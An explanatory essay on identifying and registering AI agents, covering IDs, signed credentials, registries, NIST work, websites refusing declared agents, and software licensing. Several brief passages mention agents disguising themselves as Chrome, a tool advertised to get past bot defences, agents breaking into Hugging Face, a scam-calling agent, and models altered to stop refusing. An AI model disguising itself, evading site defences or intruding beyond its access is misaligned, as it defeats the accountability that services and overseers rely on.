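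A number plate helps the victim of a crash find out who was responsible, though it doesn't make anyone a better driver. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for agents, called identity binding. A person or company first proves who they are, and a trusted system then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The name need not be public, because an intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

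An earlier paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), describes what an agent's ID might contain. The ID would uniquely identify one instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session, and could link to safety certificates or a record of past incidents.

In one of the paper's examples, a user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several helpers to share the work. Each helper's ID names the company hosting it and links to the original agent. The telephone company records the ID with each call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the original agent, and the host's records lead them to the user. The paper concedes that investigators might get the same result by tracing internet addresses, only more slowly. The scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing a host that doesn't issue them or by running the agents at home, unless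 the telephone company refused calls without an ID.

An ID also has to be hard to forge, and digital signatures can help with this. The agent signs each request with a secret key, and the service checks the signature against a matching public key. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of companies that own agents, which would store each company's public keys with a record of who owns the company. A bank could then check in milliseconds that an agent acts for a particular company, according to the paper.

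The signature proves only that whoever sent the request had the key. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that proof of a person's identity rests on a single body that persists and can't be copied, and an agent has no such body. An operator can make a thousand copies of an agent or replace its model, and each copy may behave differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends credentials that expire, cover only stated tasks and can't be transferred between agents. The firm deploying the agent would renew them whenever the model changed.

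Registration could also benefit deployers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach with two levels. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier. Standard registration would also record its purpose, its responsible deployer, the data it can use and how independently it acts, and would give the deployer some legal protection. This protection would give careful firms a reason to register, but it would not motivate people who want to stay hidden. The EU is setting up a registry of AI systems for certain high-risk uses, but *Law at the Speed of AI* estimates that most agents probably fall outside it.

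A narrower register may be easier to enforce. *AICID* (2026) proposes one for AI systems that write scientific papers. A researcher would have to register each system through ORCID, the existing identifier for scientists, and would be responsible for any fabricated data. Journals could enforce registration by rejecting papers written by unregistered systems.

The US government has started its work on agent identity with organisations' own agents. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to link an agent to a user, limit what it can do and keep a record of its actions that nobody can secretly alter. The project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. Organisations' own agents are easier to deal with because the organisations can control them, but the equivalent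 of a number plate is most needed for strangers' agents.

The project has not yet finished its guide. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments on the concept paper, and NCCoE is inviting more. NIST cannot compel anyone to follow the eventual guidance, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and the terms of software purchases.

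### Turning unidentified agents away

Most agents give websites no reliable way to identify them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only seven of the 30 agents it examined published both a stable name and the internet addresses they used, which websites need to verify that name. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

Websites currently give honest operators a reason to hide that they are running AI agents. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, changing the name their program gave but keeping the software and internet address the same. When the program identified itself as ChatGPT-User, 21% of sites refused a page that they served to Chrome, compared with 0.5% when it identified itself as Firefox. Sites had not disclosed most of these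 refusals in the file where they publish their rules for automated visitors, so an operator could not have known about them in advance.

The researchers also used a genuine Claude agent, whose address showed that it belonged to Anthropic. It received 77% of the pages that had refused an unverified program using the same name. If that share held across all the sites, about 5% of them would refuse a verified agent, instead of 21%. An independent operator without a recognised address can get even fewer refusals by claiming to be Chrome.

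A general ban on unidentified agents could therefore favour large AI companies and lead everyone else to disguise their agents. Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on what they can do. They also suggest that people who run their own agents could get IDs through an automated system modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

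Banks are better placed to insist on identification because they already know their customers and can refuse a payment. A bank could issue a credential that lets an agent spend a limited amount from one account, and cancel it if the agent malfunctioned. But many people give an agent their password, and NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that a business may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Standards for consumers' agents are at an early stage, and people will probably keep sharing passwords until the secure method is just as easy.

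Code repositories, where programmers share software and propose changes to it, could require IDs from agents that submit code. Maintainers could then block an operator whose agents flooded them with bad changes, even if the operator kept opening new accounts. Maintainers would still have to review and test the code, because an ID can't show whether it is safe. Those checks also protect them from careless or malicious humans.

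No ID requirement would have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because an intruder doesn't need to be admitted. Criminals can also steal or borrow IDs, and investigators who trust an ID too much may accuse its innocent owner. A leak or an overreaching government could also expose records of what people had asked their agents to do.

Certificates attached to an ID can mislead too. TRUSTe, an American company, certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research that found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Companies that would fail a proper check have the most reason to choose a careless certifier.

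### Codes of ethics and the engineering examination

Software developers have had professional codes for decades. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society, asks its members to avoid harm and evaluate the risks of their systems. It can expel a member for a serious violation, but nobody has to belong to the ACM to write software.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. Telling some of them to consider the ACM code had no observable effect on their answers. This result doesn't support the idea that publishing a code is enough, but it is weak evidence about a code that an employer or licensing board enforces, because the decisions were imaginary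 and carried no penalties.

American states enforce professional standards for some engineers by licensing them. In 2013 the national council of state licensing boards introduced an examination for software engineers. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and the council withdrew it after April 2019.

The examination had few candidates because engineers had little reason to take it. Most states exempt those who work on their employer's own products, and few software companies asked for the licence. The low turnout therefore doesn't show that the examination was a bad test of competence. An engineer who designs a public bridge needs a licence because the authorities will not accept plans without a licensed engineer's seal. Most software needs no such approval, so a company can release it without anyone's signature.

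The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, arguing partly that a licence would give the public false assurance. That objection is stronger for AI agents, since even their developers can't reliably predict what they will do. A licensed engineer could still check simpler matters, such as whether an agent can reach files it doesn't need. In British finance, a named senior manager already answers for the models in each area of a firm, much as an engineer answers for the designs they sign.

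Developers of open-weight models have no comparable profession, but many publish test results with their models, and some attach terms that forbid harmful uses, as Meta did with its Llama models. These terms are hard to enforce because a developer rarely knows who is running a downloaded copy. Moonshot's filtering and Z.ai's staged release were voluntary. Developers hold no licence that could be revoked for skipping such precautions, as a radio amateur's could be for ignoring the rules.

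Commercial pressure can also work against good norms. According to the 2025 index, BrowserUse advertises that its agent can get past websites' defences against bots and browse "like a human". Websites that refuse honest agents help create demand for agents like this.

Sites that host open models could enforce some norms by requiring safety test results from developers and declining to list models altered to stop them from refusing requests. Most users would probably not look elsewhere, but determined ones could still get the altered models from another site or from each other.
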